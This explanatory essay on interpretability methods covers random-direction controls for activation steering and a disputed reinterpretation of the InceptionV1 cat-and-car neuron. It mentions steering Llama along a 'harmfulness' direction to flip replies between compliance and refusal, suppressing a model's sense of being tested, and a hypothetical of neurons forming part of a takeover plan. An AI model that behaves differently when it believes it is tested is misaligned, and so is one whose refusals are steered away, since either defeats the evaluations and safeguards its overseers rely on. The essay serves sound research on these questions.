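A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so a change in behaviour after a push does not by itself show that the chosen direction controls that behaviour. In one experiment, pushing Llama's activations along a "harmfulness" direction switched 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the experiment on 100 requests and added 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while some random directions flipped more than 60% of the replies that were close to the borderline. The same control matters for system cards.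 When Anthropic suppresses a model's representation of being tested and the behaviour changes, the change is informative only if suppressing random directions of the same size does not also cause it.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends running positive controls first and calculating in advance whether an experiment is large enough to detect the effect. When an intervention gives chaotic results, researchers should check whether it steadily changes another outcome that it ought to affect. They should also report the layer of each measurement relative to the model's decision point.

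All of this evidence comes from one research programme at Distiller Labs, and no outside group has replicated it yet. It covers four open models from three families, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure on only one or two of them. The study shows that a careful researcher can make these errors, but not how common they are in other people's work.

### The cat-and-car neuron

A test against a known case can also mislead when researchers have misunderstood the case. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, contains a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often cited this neuron as proof that networks represent unrelated concepts in a single neuron, and this belief was a main reason for developing sparse autoencoders.

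On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", arguing that everyone had misread a neuron that responds to cats' faces and car fronts. Cammarata had helped write the 2020 paper that promoted the study of individual neurons in vision models. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped contour that cats' faces and car fronts share. It also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old label would not have predicted these responses, which is good evidence for the new one.

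Cammarata claims more broadly that neurons often pick up related meanings as they develop. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In another case, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words.

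He also audited a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. In a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

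The standard for "one main meaning" matters much more than the sample size, since chance would move a figure of 70% from 500 neurons by only about four points either way. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

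Nanda also doubts that labels for most neurons would give safety researchers a complete picture. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world if it fired together with one for socks. This is a strong objection to using neuron labels to show that a model is safe, but a weaker one to using them as leads to investigate.

If Cammarata is right about the original neuron, splitting it into a "cat" feature and a "car" feature no longer shows that a sparse autoencoder works. A researcher who used that split as a test would have passed a tool that missed what the neuron detects. Similarly, the steam point looked fixed until Aitken removed the dust.

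Experiments could show whether the new reading generalizes. People are good at finding a common theme in unrelated things, so an audit like Cammarata's needs a control. Researchers could mix real neurons with artificial ones, each made by combining the top examples of two randomly chosen neurons, and ask people who don't know which is which to name the single concept behind each. If people find one for most of the artificial neurons too, the 90% figure would be weak evidence about how networks work. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and Goodfire has not yet published the accompanying technical paper.
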